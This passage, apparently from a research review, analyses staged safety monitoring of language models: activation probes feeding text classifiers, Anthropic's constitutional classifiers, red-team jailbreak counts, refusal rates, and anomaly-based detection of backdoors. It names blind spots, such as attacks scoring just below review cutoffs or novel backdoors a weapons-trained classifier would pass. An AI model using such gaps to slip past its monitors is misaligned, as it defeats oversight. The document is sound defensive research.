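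The paper describes functional attribution as independent of activation-based scores, but leaves measuring that independence and testing the two together to future work. In a staged system, some agreement is desirable because the first check has to catch nearly every attack the second would catch. The two should disagree mainly about harmless cases.

Tombini, Debar and colleagues (2004) also used a staged approach for web traffic in *A serial combination of anomaly and misuse IDSes applied to HTTP traffic*, putting an anomaly detector and a signature detector in series. They sorted events into normal, intrusive and "unqualified", which covered events the system could identify neither as attacks nor as safe. They report fewer false alarms and fewer unqualified events. The third category is useful because it separates known attacks from unexplained events.

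### A probe in front of a text classifier

The best evidence on staged monitoring of a large language model comes from Anthropic. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs. Anthropic trained both on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and allowed content.

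*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three successors, aimed at jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first was a single classifier that reads the output together with the input, because some attackers had disguised outputs so that they made sense only alongside the request. The second put a classifier about a third of the size in front of a larger one. The third replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

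The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's opinion therefore still counts after it has escalated a case. The next table compares the four systems.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
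|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The compute formula explains most of the last saving. Suppose running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. The small classifier takes about 1/3 of a unit and escalated about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055, or about an eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute used by a model like Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

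The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic calculates an 87% fall, from the 0.38% of queries it reported for the original system to 0.05% for the final one. But the version of the older design in the table refused only 0.073%, and the two staged classifiers without a probe refused fewer queries than the final system. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025. It counts every refused query, including any that deserved refusal, so the share refused by mistake is at most 0.05%.

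To test detection, the researchers paid people to look for jailbreaks. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against the final system, participants found one such jailbreak, which failed on at least one of the eight questions.

That is a strong result, but one serious jailbreak is too few for a precise comparison. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the target questions and rewards changed between tests. The evidence that the final system uses far less compute is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

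Cunningham and colleagues also found evidence for combining different kinds of detector. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores stopped more attacks than either detector alone or the two text classifiers together. This fits the finding in *Activation Monitoring* that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated mistakes. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they tested on, which could inflate the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

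The measured agreement covers only attempted jailbreaks, so it is evidence about missed jailbreaks. It doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same harmless conversations. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

Both stages learned from examples of known harms, so the results are good evidence for staged checking, and no evidence for anomaly detection.

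An anomaly detector could serve as the first check. Min and colleagues' LCF, with a false positive rate of up to 15.7%, would escalate nearly three times as much traffic as Anthropic's probe, and some providers could handle that volume. But the second check would have to detect unfamiliar attacks too. If LCF flagged a new kind of backdoor and passed it to a classifier trained on weapons questions, that classifier would label it harmless.

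### Using anomaly scores to find new rules

The provider can also leave all automatic decisions to rules and probes, and use anomaly scores only to choose conversations for people to review. When reviewers find a new attack, they write a rule for it or add it to a probe's training data. Neumann and Porras recommended this approach. *Automatic generation of HTTP intrusion signatures by selective identification of anomalies* (2015) automates rule writing for web traffic by giving each request an anomaly score and using the scores to generate signatures.

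If anomaly scores only select conversations for human review, and only rules trigger automatic action, users experience only the rules' false positives. The anomaly detector's false alarms take up reviewers' time, but the provider can set the amount of time in advance. Reviewing the 100 highest-scoring conversations a day, at five minutes each, takes one person a little over eight hours. However, a new attack succeeds until someone finds it and writes a rule for it.

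This arrangement suits attacks that people repeat. Suppose 20 conversations a day use the same new jailbreak, and each has a 5% chance of being among the 100 that reviewers read. If those chances are independent, reviewers see at least one of them on the first day with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and within a week they are almost certain to. A detector that misses 95% of individual cases can still be good enough to expose the attack. For an attack that happens only once, the chance stays at 5%.

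This could be too optimistic for two reasons. First, with a million conversations a day, the top 100 are the top 0.01%, so a 5% chance means the detector ranks attacks there 500 times as often as random ranking would. Second, conversations that use the same jailbreak probably have similar scores, so all 20 might fall just below the cutoff every day. Reviewing some conversations from slightly further down the list would help with the second problem.

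Reviewers also need to know which flagged conversations belong together, because one example is a poor basis for a rule. Functional attribution may help group them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports an experiment on a language model with two backdoors that had different triggers and different fixed replies. Correlations between loss traces separated the two kinds of backdoored answer from each other and from normal answers. The different replies could account for some of that separation, so a harder test would use two backdoors that produce the same reply.

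The paper also suggests using collected attacks in the anomaly score itself, by rating a new case as more suspicious if its losses rise and fall with those of known bad cases. The detector would then contain a signature as well as a model of normal behavior.
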